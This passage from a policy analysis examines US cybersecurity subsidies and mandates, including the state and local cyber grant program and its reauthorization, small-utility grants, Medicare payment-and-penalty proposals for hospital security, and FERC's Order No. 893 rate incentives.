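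Competition can also discourage bus companies from buying security that mainly protects the public. A remote shutdown system could stop a hijacker from driving a bus into a crowd, but few passengers would pay a higher fare for it. If only one company installs the system, its costs are higher than its rivals'. A grant reduces that disadvantage, but a rule requiring every company to install the system would remove it. Companies could then pass the cost on to passengers without losing them to a cheaper competitor.

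Competitive grants may also favor larger companies, which can more easily raise the match and spare staff to write the application. The American Bus Association, the industry's trade group, advised companies in *Don't Miss This Funding Opportunity* (2026) to start early because registration and paperwork take time. Paying half the cost for every company that met a set standard would treat competitors more equally but would need a larger budget.

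The seven applicants that DHS turned down in 2025 are too few to show how much security the grants add. Comparing charter companies just above and just below the 50-trip limit might reveal more.

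## Federal cybersecurity grants for states and rural utilities

In 2021 Congress created the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program through the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, with $1 billion over four years. The port and intercity bus programs normally fix the recipient's share of the cost, but under this program the states' share of a project's cost would rise every year, from 10 percent at first to 40 percent by the end. The same act set up a Department of Energy program to help small electricity utilities defend their networks.

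Cyberattacks on state and local governments and rural utilities usually harm outsiders less than attacks on ports do. When hackers shut down a county's payroll or emergency dispatch system, most of the harm falls on the county's own residents, who also pay its taxes and elect its leaders. The argument for federal money therefore depends more on who the attackers are and what small governments can afford. Representative Andy Ogles told a House hearing in 2026 that rural counties have limited budgets but face Chinese and Russian hackers, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders renew call for cyber grant program's renewal*.

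### How the money reaches a county

A state first forms a planning committee that includes local governments, schools and public health bodies. At least half of the members must have professional experience in cybersecurity or information technology. The committee writes a plan for how the state and its local governments will track their computer systems, monitor network traffic, find weaknesses and recover from attacks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, reviews the plan, and FEMA manages the grants.

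The act divides the money by formula. Each state gets a minimum, and states with larger total and rural populations get more. As with the transit allocations, evaluators therefore have no rejected applicants to study.

The state must pass at least 80 percent of its grant to local governments, and at least 25 percent of the grant must reach rural areas. For a $5 million grant, that means at least $4 million for local governments and at least $1.25 million for rural areas, and the two amounts can overlap. If the local governments agree, the state can give them services instead of cash. It can sign one contract for many towns, so a town with no computer staff does not have to choose and run a system itself.

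The act also limits the federal share of the cost. States that apply as a group pay 10 percentage points less than a state applying alone. The last column shows how much recipients would have had to contribute to use all the federal money if each had applied alone.

| Fiscal year | Federal money ($ millions) | Maximum federal share, single state | Maximum federal share, group | Match needed ($ millions) |
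|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 200 | 90% | 100% | 22 |
| 2023 | 400 | 80% | 90% | 100 |
| 2024 | 300 | 70% | 80% | 129 |
| 2025 | 100 | 60% | 70% | 67 |

The match rate rose every year, but the amount recipients had to contribute fell by almost half in 2025 because Congress provided so little funding for that year. Over the four years, they would have had to contribute just under $320 million. If they contributed no more than that, the program's additionality ratio would be at most about 1.32.

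DHS can waive or reduce the match for a state in economic hardship, but a poor county in a prosperous state may get no relief unless the state pays the county's share.

### What the early projects paid for

GAO counted 839 projects worth $172 million in 33 states and territories as of August 1, 2024, according to StateScoop's *Cyber grant uncertainty puts state programs in limbo, GAO report shows*. The average project cost the federal government about $205,000.

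| Purpose | Federal money ($ millions) |
|---|---|
| More than one purpose | 75 |
| Identifying systems and risks | 42 |
| Detecting attacks | 22 |
| Protecting systems | 20 |
| Remainder | 13 |

The $42 million was probably for "identify", a widely used federal cybersecurity framework's term for listing an organization's systems and assessing their risks. StateScoop described it as money for "identity", which would mean passwords and other login controls, but the next two categories match the framework's "detect" and "protect" functions.

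If so, much of the early money helped governments find out what they needed to fix. That is a sensible first step, but an assessment protects nothing until somebody acts on it. Maryland's chief information officer, Katie Savage, said her state was using the grants both to assess local systems and to repair them. She said 40 counties were taking part, but Maryland has only 23, so she probably meant local governments of all kinds.

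The $172 million was about a sixth of the program's total budget, almost three years after Congress passed the act. Some officials told GAO that they had struggled to administer the grants because their staff lacked experience or kept leaving. A small government may therefore need both money for the match and help managing the grant.

Officials also found it hard to raise the matching funds. Many states don't set aside a fixed share of their budgets for cybersecurity, so officials have to argue for each project separately. One official told GAO that some localities had to choose between paving roads and defending their networks. Supplanting is also harder to detect without a fixed budget, because auditors have no regular level of spending to compare with what a state spends after the grant arrives.

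Tennessee has published some of the most specific results. Its chief information officer, Kristin Darby, testified that $21 million in grants had secured almost 90,000 endpoints (devices such as laptops and servers) across local governments. The state had also trained more than 21,000 local employees. The grants come to about $233 per endpoint, which overstates the cost of protecting a device because the money also bought training, firewalls and disaster recovery systems.

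These are Tennessee's own figures, and Darby gave them while asking Congress to renew the program. They measure output, not how many of the devices already had some protection, how many attacks the new software stopped, or what the counties would have bought without a grant. The share of protected devices in each county before and after the grant would be more informative.

### Does a rising match end the need for grants?

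A rising match might gradually end recipients' reliance on federal money by giving them time to make room in their budgets. It might also force out governments that cannot pay it, leaving the grants to those that need them least.

Suppose two counties each want a monitoring service that costs $100,000 a year. The richer county would buy it without a grant. The poorer one would not, but it can find $10,000 if the federal government pays the rest. These invented figures show how the result depends on whether the poorer county can keep up as the match rises:

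| Federal share | Counties taking part | Federal cost | Extra security spending | Additionality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Both | $180,000 | $100,000 | 0.56 |
| 60% | Both | $120,000 | $100,000 | 0.83 |
| 60% | Richer county only | $60,000 | $0 | 0 |

If the poorer county can raise $40,000, the higher local match saves federal money without reducing protection. If it drops out, the federal government pays only for a service that the richer county would have bought anyway.

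The end of the program also raises a recipient's costs much more than any of the yearly increases. A county's bill for the service would rise from $10,000 to $40,000 over the four grant years, then jump to $100,000 when the grants stopped. A schedule that moved recipients gradually to paying the full cost would need more steps or a smaller last one. The timing can differ from the table because each year's award keeps its own match rate even if the recipient spends the money later.

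Some of the evidence suggests that states were not ready to take over the funding. Officials told GAO that they did not know how they would pay for their projects after the program ended. Some planned to use other federal grants, which would leave them dependent on federal money, and several said that even those would not be enough. In 2026 Darby warned that local governments would lose subscription services if the money stopped, much as transit agencies can lose patrols.

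Darby's warning also bears on additionality. If counties would cancel the services without the grants, the grants probably paid for protection that the counties would not have bought themselves. If they keep paying, the matching requirement may have prepared them to take over the cost, or they may have been able to afford the services from the start. Their cybersecurity budgets from before 2022 would help distinguish these cases. Officials who want the grants renewed also have a reason to predict cancellations, so whether counties keep the services will be better evidence than the testimony.

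New York's director of security and intelligence, Colin Ahern, suggested that Congress drop the match to help smaller jurisdictions. Owners in the port program took up money much faster when Congress waived their share, which supports part of his argument. A grant with no match would also be more attractive to governments that could have paid. Congress could instead lower the match only for poor or very small governments, which would cost less than dropping it for every state.

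The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a nonprofit that sent attack warnings to about 18,000 public bodies and infrastructure operators, began to charge for membership after the federal government cut its funding. States cannot spend the cybersecurity grants on that membership. A county could therefore have to pay both a higher match and a membership fee for warnings it used to get free.

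### Whether the program has expired

News reports differ on whether the program has ended, partly because it needs both an authorization, which allows DHS to make grants under the program's rules, and an appropriation, which provides the money. The 2021 act supplied both, appropriating all $1 billion in advance for fiscal years 2022 to 2025. After that, Congress could extend the authorization without providing new money.

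The original authority expired on September 30, 2025. *Congress Considers Bills to Reauthorize State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program*, a National Association of Counties article by Dowdall and Conover, reports that Congress extended it to January 30, 2026 in a November funding law. Route Fifty later reported that the authority would last until September 2026, which suggests a longer extension, although it attributed that date to the 2025 funding deal.

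Quinlan (2026) reported in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities* that the program had expired in September 2025 and that Congress had not yet renewed it. This fairly describes the original four years of funding but omits the temporary extensions of the program's authority.

The next deadline was September 30, 2026. In early September, President Trump signed a stopgap funding law that keeps the government open until December 11. MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs* lists three technology and cybersecurity authorities that the Senate's version extended, and the grant program is not among them. The program's authority may still have been extended, because the bill also carried forward several sections of an earlier law by number, without describing what they do.

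The stopgap does little to solve the funding problem. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) generally continues spending at the 2026 rate, but it bars agencies from using that money to start or resume activities that had no funding in 2026. It also forbids new grants that would limit Congress's choices in the final budget. A cybersecurity program with no 2026 appropriation would therefore get nothing under the stopgap's general terms, even if its authority were still in force.

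States can keep spending earlier awards until their deadlines. The end of new funding will therefore affect counties at different times, as their projects and subscriptions run out.

### A long authorization or a short one

In November 2025 the House passed the *Protecting Information by Local Leaders for Agency Resilience Act*, or PILLAR Act, by voice vote. It would renew the program through fiscal year 2033 and keep the federal share at its 2025 rates, 60 percent for a single state and 70 percent for a group, so the match would stop rising.

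The PILLAR Act would require states' plans to measure progress towards taking over some or all of the cost of what the grants had paid for. This would track a state's independence from the grants more directly than the old schedule did, but the bill sets no deadline for reaching it.

The bill would also pay states a small bonus for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, as well as a password. From fiscal year 2028, the federal share would rise by 5 percentage points for a state that "implements or enables" this protection for critical infrastructure by October 1, 2027. The bonus would be $50,000 on a $1 million project. It might lead a state that has nearly finished the work to speed up, but a state that has already finished would receive it without doing any more work.

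Dowdall and Conover describe the condition as full implementation, which is stricter than the bill's wording. A state might argue that it had "enabled" the protection by making it available, even if many employees had not turned it on. The bonus would improve security more if states had to show how many accounts used the protection.

The bill would extend the program to operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as water pumps. A local government that had received nothing within 60 days of the expected payment date could ask DHS to fund it directly. This would partly protect counties from delays by state governments, but DHS would have more small recipients to manage.

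Senators Maggie Hassan and John Cornyn introduced a separate renewal bill in December 2025. Route Fifty reports that it would extend the program for one year, while SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026) reports that the bills in both chambers run through 2033. A one-year extension would give states little confidence to sign long contracts. Darby and Ahern both asked Congress for steady multiyear funding.

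Neither length of authorization guarantees that funding. Dowdall and Conover note that the PILLAR Act contains no appropriation, so Congress would decide the amount each year, although Quinlan wrote that the act would fund the program through 2033. A one-year authorization with $300 million appropriated would buy more security next year than a longer one with no money appropriated.

In June 2026 a coalition of state and local associations asked the Senate for that $300 million. The request is a fifth higher than the program's average annual budget of $250 million ($1 billion over four years), though Quinlan called the two roughly equal. Other groups have called for $4.5 billion over two years, which is nine times that average each year. All of these groups represent possible recipients, and their requests do not show how much of the money would replace local spending.

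Quinlan reported in September that the PILLAR Act had stalled in the Senate. State officials were still pressing for reauthorization in November, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026). The wider budget was also unsettled at the start of December 2026. According to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none. Senate appropriators had, however, published a Homeland Security bill. The law firm Steptoe wrote on November 20 in *The Topline* (2026) that no agreement was in sight before the December 11 deadline.

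Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. The PILLAR Act and the Senate bill will expire when the current Congress ends that month, unless lawmakers first pass them or include their provisions in a larger law. The new Congress could take up the same text, but supporters would have to start over in both chambers.

### Help for small electricity utilities

The Energy Department's program addresses the higher cost of security per customer at small utilities. To pay for a monitoring service that costs $300,000 a year, a cooperative with 10,000 customers would have to charge each of them $30 a year, while a utility with a million customers could charge 30 cents. Larger utilities can also ask their regulators to let them recover security costs through higher rates.

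The 2021 act authorized $250 million for the program over fiscal years 2022 to 2026. Rural electric cooperatives and utilities owned by local governments can apply, as can nonprofit groups working with at least six such utilities. Investor-owned utilities can also apply if they sell less than 4 million megawatt-hours a year. That limit is fairly generous, because that much electricity would supply more than 350,000 average American homes.

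If a grant replaces a cooperative's own spending, the savings go to its customers, who own it. At an investor-owned utility, shareholders may keep some of the savings until regulators next adjust rates.

The United States has roughly 2,900 cooperative and publicly owned electric utilities. Split evenly, the $250 million would give each about $17,000 a year for five years, too little to pay for one full-time security analyst. The department therefore has to choose among utilities or find ways for them to share services.

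The act gives priority to utilities with limited cybersecurity resources and to those whose equipment matters to the wider power grid or national defense. These priorities can conflict. A tiny cooperative may be the least able to pay for security, but an attack on it might cut power to only a few towns. An attack on a larger utility with an important substation could do much more harm outside its own area, but that utility may already have to meet security standards for the grid. Part of its grant could then pay for work the law already requires, as in the port program.

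Utilities can use the program to install security technology and join services that share warnings about attacks. The department can also provide technical assistance by sending experts to assess a network, train staff or plan improvements. A utility without security staff may get more from this help than from cash, since it may not know what to buy.

In 2023 the department announced a prize competition for these utilities, with $8.96 million in cash and technical assistance. The competition had three stages, in which utilities committed to improving their security, planned the work and then started it. Paying by stage lets the department stop supporting a utility that makes no progress. It also favors utilities that had already planned their improvements, so a winner's progress is weak evidence that the prize worked.

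## Hospital cybersecurity: payments first, penalties later

In March 2024 the Biden administration proposed using Medicare payments to improve hospital cybersecurity. Its budget for fiscal year 2025 would have given hospitals money to adopt certain protections, then cut Medicare payments to those that still lacked them.

At the time, a cyberattack on Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth Group company that processes medical claims, had been disrupting hospitals and pharmacies for weeks. Some of the loss from attacks like this falls on patients rather than the hospital, because they may wait longer for treatment when its systems fail.

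### What the budget would have paid and withheld

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had already published voluntary cybersecurity goals for health care in January 2024, divided into essential practices and more demanding enhanced practices. Deputy Secretary Andrea Palm said HHS hoped to move from a voluntary system to a mandatory one, Healthcare Dive reported. The budget set out the schedule, which HFMA, an association of hospital finance managers, included in its summary, *Highlights of the Administration’s FY 2025 Budget* (2024).

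| Fiscal years | Payments to hospitals | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | $800 million for about 2,000 high-needs hospitals to adopt essential practices | None |
| 2029–2030 | $500 million for all hospitals to adopt enhanced practices | The whole annual Medicare increase, for hospitals without the essential practices |
| 2031 onwards | None | The whole annual increase plus 1 percent of base payments, for hospitals without the required essential and enhanced practices |

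The annual increase is based on the "market basket", an index of what hospitals pay for wages, supplies and other inputs. A hospital that lost the increase would receive the old rates while its costs kept rising. Medicare pays critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, under a different system based on their costs. These hospitals would have lost at most 1 percent of their payments, including any penalty they already owed under Medicare's rules on electronic records.

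CHIME (2024), an association of health technology executives, noted that the money for both funds would have come from Medicare's Hospital Insurance Trust Fund. Payroll taxes supply most of the trust fund's income, so workers and employers would have borne most of the cost.

HFMA lists the ten-year cost as $1.348 billion, $48 million more than the two funds combined. If officials had expected to withhold large sums from hospitals, the net cost should have been lower than the payments. They may have expected nearly every hospital to comply, or left the penalties out of the estimate.

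### Why the penalty matters more at a large hospital

The $800 million fund averages $400,000 per hospital over two years. Suppose a hospital has $100 million in Medicare payments subject to the penalty and is due a 3 percent increase in 2029. If it hasn't adopted the essential practices, it could lose the entire increase, or $3 million in one year, which is seven and a half times the average grant. From 2031, the additional 1 percent penalty would cost it roughly another $1 million a year.

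Suppose also that the practices cost this hospital $2 million to install and $500,000 a year to run. The grant covers a fifth of the installation cost, or $400,000. A hospital that would not spend $2 million on its own is unlikely to spend $1.6 million. But the maximum penalty exceeds the first-year cost of $2.5 million, so the hospital would comply even without a grant. The grant then replaces money the hospital would have spent anyway, and its own additionality ratio is zero. At most, it might lead the hospital to start the work earlier.

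The result is different at a small hospital with $5 million in affected payments. Losing a 3 percent increase would cost it $150,000 a year. If it is a critical access hospital, the 1 percent cap limits the loss to $50,000, so the average grant equals eight years of penalties. If the practices cost $300,000 a year to run, the hospital would save money by accepting the penalty, even after the grant had paid for installation. The penalty would exceed that running cost only for an ordinary hospital with more than $10 million in affected payments, or a critical access hospital with more than $30 million.

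The penalty would therefore put the most pressure on hospitals with large Medicare revenues, many of which can pay for security themselves. Small hospitals might need the grant to install the protections, but the budget offered them little help with running costs after 2028. A better-targeted plan would give small hospitals more money for longer and rely on the penalty for large ones.

Paying first also weakens the government's leverage over hospitals. Once they have the money, they can lobby Congress to postpone or repeal the penalty, and a hospital that expects this to succeed has less reason to prepare. The government could reduce this problem by withholding part of the grant until an inspector confirms that the protections work.

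### The precedent of electronic health records

Medicare had already used bonuses, then penalties, to get hospitals to replace paper files with electronic health records. The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act of 2009 (HITECH) offered payments to hospitals that adopted the records. In 2015, Medicare began to penalize hospitals that did not meet its standards. HHS planned to place the new cybersecurity penalties in the program that grew out of HITECH, according to Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2024).

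Julia Adler-Milstein of the University of Michigan and Ashish Jha of Harvard tested whether HITECH had worked by comparing 4,268 hospitals that could claim the payments with 851 that could not, using data from 2008 to 2015, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*. The table shows how many percentage points the share of hospitals with electronic records grew each year. The adoption rates appear in the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017).

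| Hospitals | Before the payments (2008–2010) | After they began (2011–2015) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 3.2 | 14.2 | 11.0 |
| Ineligible | 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore 7.8 percentage points a year, which is much stronger evidence than the port or transit programs have produced.

Even so, many hospitals would have adopted the records without HITECH. If adoption at eligible hospitals had sped up only as much as at ineligible ones, it would have grown by 6.4 percentage points a year, 45 percent of the growth that occurred. Health Data Management's statement that adoption would not have happened without the federal money is therefore too strong.

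Over five years, 7.8 percentage points a year comes to about 1,660 extra hospitals with electronic records. HITECH paid acute care hospitals $21 billion in incentives, or roughly $13 million for each extra adopter. This rough estimate leaves out any benefit from hospitals adopting sooner or buying better systems than they otherwise would have.

The comparison may also overstate the effect, because eligible hospitals were already adopting the records faster than ineligible ones before the payments began. New technology often spreads slowly at first and then speeds up, so the gap might have widened even without the payments.

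Eligible hospitals knew years in advance that penalties would follow the payments. The study therefore measured their response to both, and cannot show how many would have adopted electronic health records for the payments alone. Relias Media's *HITECH Incentives Made a Difference in Hospital EHR Adoption* (2017) nevertheless presented the study as proof that payments work at least as well as penalties.

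Fierce Healthcare's *Researchers* (2017) reported that the team that studied HITECH suggested it could be a model for encouraging other valuable technologies. The cybersecurity plan copied HITECH's order, with payments first and penalties later, but offered much less money. HITECH's $21 billion averaged about $4.9 million for each eligible hospital in the study, or 12 times the average grant from the $800 million fund. If the $500 million for enhanced practices were split among the same number of hospitals, each would get about $117,000. HITECH is therefore weak evidence that such small payments would change what hospitals do.

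Wider adoption alone did not show that HITECH was worth the money. In Medical Xpress' *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017), Adler-Milstein acknowledged that the money might not yet feel well spent because the records had many problems, but she expected it to look worthwhile in a decade. Cybersecurity would be harder to judge because evaluators can see whether doctors use electronic records, but installing the required security software doesn't prove that a hospital is secure. It might still have a weak password on an important server.

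### The Senate bill

Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner introduced the *Health Infrastructure Security and Accountability Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024) in September 2024. It contained the same two funds as the budget, for the same years, but added security standards for the whole health care industry.

The bill's broad definition of high-needs hospitals included rural hospitals, tribal hospitals, hospitals in Puerto Rico and hospitals with an especially large share of low-income Medicare patients. Critical access hospitals could claim money too. A hospital would have requested its share of the fund without having to match the money or prove beforehand that it had adopted any security practices. HHS would have started choosing the essential practices in fiscal year 2027, the same year payments began, so some hospitals could have received money before they knew exactly what to buy.

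The Medicare penalties would have started much lower than the budget's maximum and risen each year. The last two columns apply both plans to the hospital with $100 million in affected payments and a 3 percent annual increase, ignoring growth in its payments.

| Fiscal year | Practices required | Cut in the annual increase (percentage points) | Cut in base payments | Penalty under the bill | Maximum penalty under the budget |
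|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Essential | 0.25 | None | $250,000 | $3 million |
| 2030 | Essential | 0.50 | 0.25% | $750,000 | $3 million |
| 2031 | Enhanced | 0.75 | 0.50% | $1.25 million | $4 million |
| 2032 | Enhanced | 1.00 | 0.75% | $1.75 million | $4 million |
| 2033 | Enhanced | 1.00 | 1.00% | $2 million | $4 million |

A hospital that never complied would lose $6 million under the bill over the five years, a third of the budget's maximum. The gentle start gives hospitals time to prepare, but it also gives some a reason to wait. If the example hospital delayed the work until 2031, it would pay $1 million in penalties but save $1 million in running costs. It would also put off spending the $2 million for installation by two years.

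HHS could exempt a hospital that faced significant hardship, such as a bankruptcy, a natural disaster or poor internet access, from the penalty. HHS would have to renew the exemption every year and could normally grant it for no more than five years.

The bill also covered organizations not subject to Medicare's hospital penalties. HHS would set minimum security standards for "covered entities", such as hospitals and insurers, and for "business associates", the contractors that handle patient data for them. Organizations whose failure would seriously disrupt health care, or that were important to national security, would have to meet enhanced standards. HHS would review both sets of standards every two years.

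Each organization would have to analyze its risks every year, write a recovery plan and run a stress test to see whether it could restore essential services after an attack. Its chief executive and its head of information security would have to sign a statement that it met the standards, and the organization would publish that statement online.

Each organization would also have to hire an independent auditor every year. HHS would audit at least 20 organizations a year. Even if it audited only hospitals, 20 audits would cover fewer than one in 200 of those that were eligible for HITECH. Enforcement would therefore depend mainly on auditors whom the organizations chose and paid, although HHS's inspector general could set rules for their independence and expertise. HHS could waive the audits and reports if they would overburden an organization.

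The Health Infrastructure Security and Accountability Act would set minimum fines for breaking the security standards, from $500 for an unknowing violation to $250,000 for willful neglect left uncorrected, according to the Senate Finance Committee's summary of the bill. Failing to report or cooperate with an audit could cost an organization up to $5,000 a day, and anyone who knowingly submitted false information could face up to ten years in prison.

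The bill would use public money to help hospitals improve their security, but the industry would pay for this oversight through a fee based on each organization's revenue, capped at a total of $40 million in 2026 and $50 million in 2027.

It also provided that if an attack disrupted Medicare claims and left a hospital short of cash, HHS could advance it money and deduct the amount from later claims. This would help the hospital stay open without permanently covering its losses, so it should do less than a bailout to weaken the hospital's incentive to invest in security.

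### The hospitals' objections

The American Hospital Association (AHA), the industry's main trade group, supported HHS's voluntary goals but opposed the penalties. In a 2024 statement to a House subcommittee, *Fiscal Year 2025 Department of Health and Human Services Budget*, the AHA argued that hospitals were not the main source of cyber risk in health care. Of the 2023 breaches that exposed more than a million records, over 95 percent involved contractors and other organizations outside hospitals, including the federal agency that runs Medicare.

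These figures support regulating contractors, but they are a poor guide to the danger inside hospitals. Counting only breaches of more than a million records skews the list toward organizations that hold data from many hospitals or insurers, because most single hospitals do not have a million patients. A criminal gang could shut down a small hospital's emergency room and expose only a few thousand records.

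The Senate bill addressed much of the objection by applying its standards to contractors as well. In a statement released by the Senate Finance Committee (2024) at the bill's launch, Palm called for mandatory requirements for "all organizations that hold sensitive data". The bill's Medicare penalties would still have applied only to hospitals, but they were also the only organizations eligible for money from its two funds.

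AHA also argued that fines and payment cuts would drain hospitals' cybersecurity budgets, and that the benefit to each hospital would be "extremely limited". $400,000 is small beside the cost of running a hospital, which supports the claim about benefits. The objection to penalties is strongest for a hospital that wants to comply but cannot raise the money, because losing Medicare income over weak security would leave it even less to spend on improvements. The Senate bill's hardship exemption would protect some of these hospitals from the penalty, but would leave their patients with weak security.

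The argument is less convincing for a hospital that can afford the practices, because the hospital can avoid the penalty by adopting them. HHS Secretary Xavier Becerra promised initial support but said the government would eventually tell hospitals, "You had your chance." He also argued from external loss, saying that unprotected hospitals made things harder for everyone else.

AHA also objected that the penalties treated hospitals as if they were to blame for crimes against them. But both plans penalized hospitals for failing to adopt the practices, whether or not they were attacked, so a hospital that adopted them and still suffered a breach would not lose its Medicare increase.

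The association wanted the government to pursue the attackers instead, using intelligence and military powers where necessary. Hospitals cannot do that themselves, so public spending on it would be unlikely to replace their own security spending. It would also protect hospitals too poor to buy better defenses. But many attackers operate from countries that do not cooperate with American law enforcement, as the association pointed out, so hospitals would still need good security of their own.

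### What happened to the proposals

Congress did not enact the budget's hospital plan, which would have made its first payments in fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. In April 2026 the Trump administration proposed cutting HHS's discretionary funding for that year by 12.5 percent. *Administration Proposes to Cut FY 2027 HHS Budget* (Kozminski, 2026), a short summary for an association of safety-net hospitals, lists money to modernize Medicare's computer systems but no fund for hospital cybersecurity.

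The Wyden and Warner bill went to the Senate Finance Committee and expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. In December 2025, Warner and Senators Bill Cassidy, Maggie Hassan and John Cornyn introduced the Health Care Cybersecurity and Resiliency Act. Congress had made no sweeping changes to health care cybersecurity by then, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan health care cybersecurity legislation returns to address a cornucopia of issues*.

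The newer bill also combines money with requirements. It would create grants to help health care organizations plan for and respond to cyberattacks, Axios' *Congress plans new response to health cyberattacks* (2026) reported. Every organization covered by the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, would have to meet minimum standards, whether or not it received a grant. Hooper Lundy's *Senate Committee Passes Cybersecurity Bill* (2026) lists standards such as multi-factor authentication, encryption, regular audits and penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a system.

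The Senate health committee approved the bill 22 to 1 in February 2026 and sent it to the full Senate on March 23 (U.S. Senate, *S. 3315*, 2026). The vote shows support in both parties for some kind of mandatory standard. But like the bills to renew the state cybersecurity grants, it will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

HHS can also impose requirements without a new law. In January 2025, under President Biden, it published a proposal to strengthen the HIPAA Security Rule, which governs how health care organizations and their contractors protect electronic patient data. The Trump administration kept the proposal on its agenda and aimed to finish it by May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Health Data Rule Update Targeted for Finish in 2026* (2025).

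HHS missed that date. Its 2026 agenda reclassified the rule as a "long-term action" and moved the expected completion to July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* cautioned that the new date is an estimate with no legal force and that HHS could still change the proposal.

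The rule would cover contractors, which addresses part of AHA's complaint about the budget plan, but it would not provide the plan's $800 million. If HHS completes the rule before Congress creates a fund, high-needs hospitals will have to pay for the new protections themselves or find other grants.

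## Higher utility rates and tax credits in place of grants

An electricity utility with regulated prices can usually recover its security costs from customers, but a hospital facing new security rules cannot count on doing so. State commissions set most of the prices that households pay. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the rates for sending power across state lines and selling it wholesale. Congress told FERC to create a financial incentive for utilities to spend more on cybersecurity in the 2021 infrastructure act, which also funded the cybersecurity grants for states and rural utilities.

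### Why security expenses earn no profit

A regulator normally sets a utility's prices so that they bring in enough to cover its costs and a fair return for its investors:

yearly revenue = operating expenses + depreciation + taxes + (rate base × allowed rate of return)

A utility's rate base is the money that investors have put into the business and customers have not yet paid back. If the utility buys $10 million of computer equipment, its rate base grows by $10 million. Customers repay that amount over the equipment's life and also pay a return on the unpaid balance.

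If the utility instead pays a security company $10 million to watch its networks, that is an operating expense. Customers repay it almost immediately, so investors have no money tied up and earn nothing on it. This is fair to investors, but it gives managers who want higher profits a reason to prefer equipment to services, even where a service would protect the network better. That preference matters more in cybersecurity than in most of a utility's work because, as FERC observed, companies now rent much of the software they used to buy.

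### How Order No. 893 works

FERC's *Incentives for Advanced Cybersecurity Investment* (Order No. 893, 2023) lets a utility put certain cybersecurity expenses in its rate base as a regulatory asset and recover them over as many as five years. Monitoring, training, labor and software subscriptions can qualify.

A utility can apply if it has, or will have, cost-based rates on file with FERC. FERC counted about 1,669 eligible utilities. Companies that sell power at market prices can take part only if they switch to cost-based rates. James Danly, the only commissioner to dissent, objected that this left out more than 2,500 sellers, whose power stations also need protection. California's utility regulator and state water project supported the exclusion. They argued that an incentive for these sellers would interfere with competitive markets, since a generator that could bill its security costs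 separately would have an advantage over its rivals.

A utility can qualify in three ways. The easiest is to choose an item from FERC's prequalified list, which began with two. One is membership of the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program, through which utilities and the Energy Department exchange warnings about attacks. The other is monitoring for intruders inside the utility's own networks. FERC presumes that both improve security, but an opponent can try to show that they would not at a particular utility.

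For anything else, the utility has to describe its existing defenses and show how the new spending would materially improve them. FERC looks for a technical measure that an agency such as CISA or the FBI has recommended in an alert, and checks it against federal cybersecurity guidelines.

The third way to earn the incentive is to comply early with a security standard that FERC has approved but not yet made mandatory. A utility that makes an upgrade in January for a standard that takes effect in July can earn the incentive for six months (Morgan Lewis, *Why Haven’t FERC Cybersecurity Incentives Incentivized Cybersecurity Investments by Electric Utilities?*, 2024). The Maryland and Pennsylvania utility commissions warned that utilities might delay new standards to keep collecting the money. FERC acknowledged that the people who draft the standards might extend the timetable, and said it would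 consider whether each timetable was reasonable.

All three routes require the spending to be voluntary, so an expense does not qualify if a law, a reliability standard, a merger condition or a legal settlement already requires it. The utility must also attest that it has not been paying for materially the same thing for more than three months. For example, it can claim for training on a new system but not for the basic course its staff take every year.

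This test is stricter than the port program's, which allows grants to pay for security that the law already requires. But a utility can still truthfully sign the statement for new spending that it would have made without the incentive, such as network monitoring it decided to buy last month.

FERC made an exception for information-sharing programs. Existing members can claim the incentive on their future costs, with no five-year limit. The California agencies objected that a utility that has already joined and can recover its fees in full needs no further encouragement. FERC replied that Congress had told it to reward participation, and that each member's information also helps the others. The benefit to other members is a good reason to attract new ones, but if an existing member would have stayed anyway, customers pay more and get no additional information.

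For other spending, a utility can defer expenses from the first five years after FERC's approval, and it spreads each year's expenses over up to five more years. If the measure becomes mandatory in the meantime, the utility recovers the remaining balance that year and stops earning a return on it.

By June 1 each year, the utility has to report what it bought and which accounts it used, in enough detail to separate the new spending from its ordinary security work. The National Rural Electric Cooperative Association asked FERC to check whether the purchases had improved security as promised. FERC declined, partly because the checks would burden utilities and partly because nobody can know which attacks a defense has deterred. Even so, FERC could have asked utilities to test their defenses with staged intrusions.

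FERC also considered paying for results by linking a utility's rates to the number and severity of its cybersecurity incidents. No commenter supported the idea. The Iowa Utilities Board said tracing a failure to a particular company or process would often be difficult. Such a payment would also reward a utility that failed to notice intruders. Danly thought that Congress had required FERC to offer this option and that FERC could have let utilities propose their own measures.

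### Why FERC dropped the bonus

FERC originally proposed a second incentive in its draft of the rule, *Incentives for Advanced Cybersecurity Investment* (2022). It would have added 2 percentage points to the return on equity (the return shareholders earn), but only for eligible cybersecurity investments. FERC argued that these investments cost so little compared with power lines that a smaller bonus might not change a utility's decisions.

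Critics disputed that the sums were small. A group of utilities that depend on other companies' power lines pointed out that Duke Energy had invested more than $137 million in its cybersecurity program. Dominion Energy Virginia had won state approval to spend $910.3 million over ten years, although that included physical security and telecommunications. The Michigan Public Service Commission argued that the risk of financial damage from a cyberattack already gave utilities a much stronger incentive than the bonus would.

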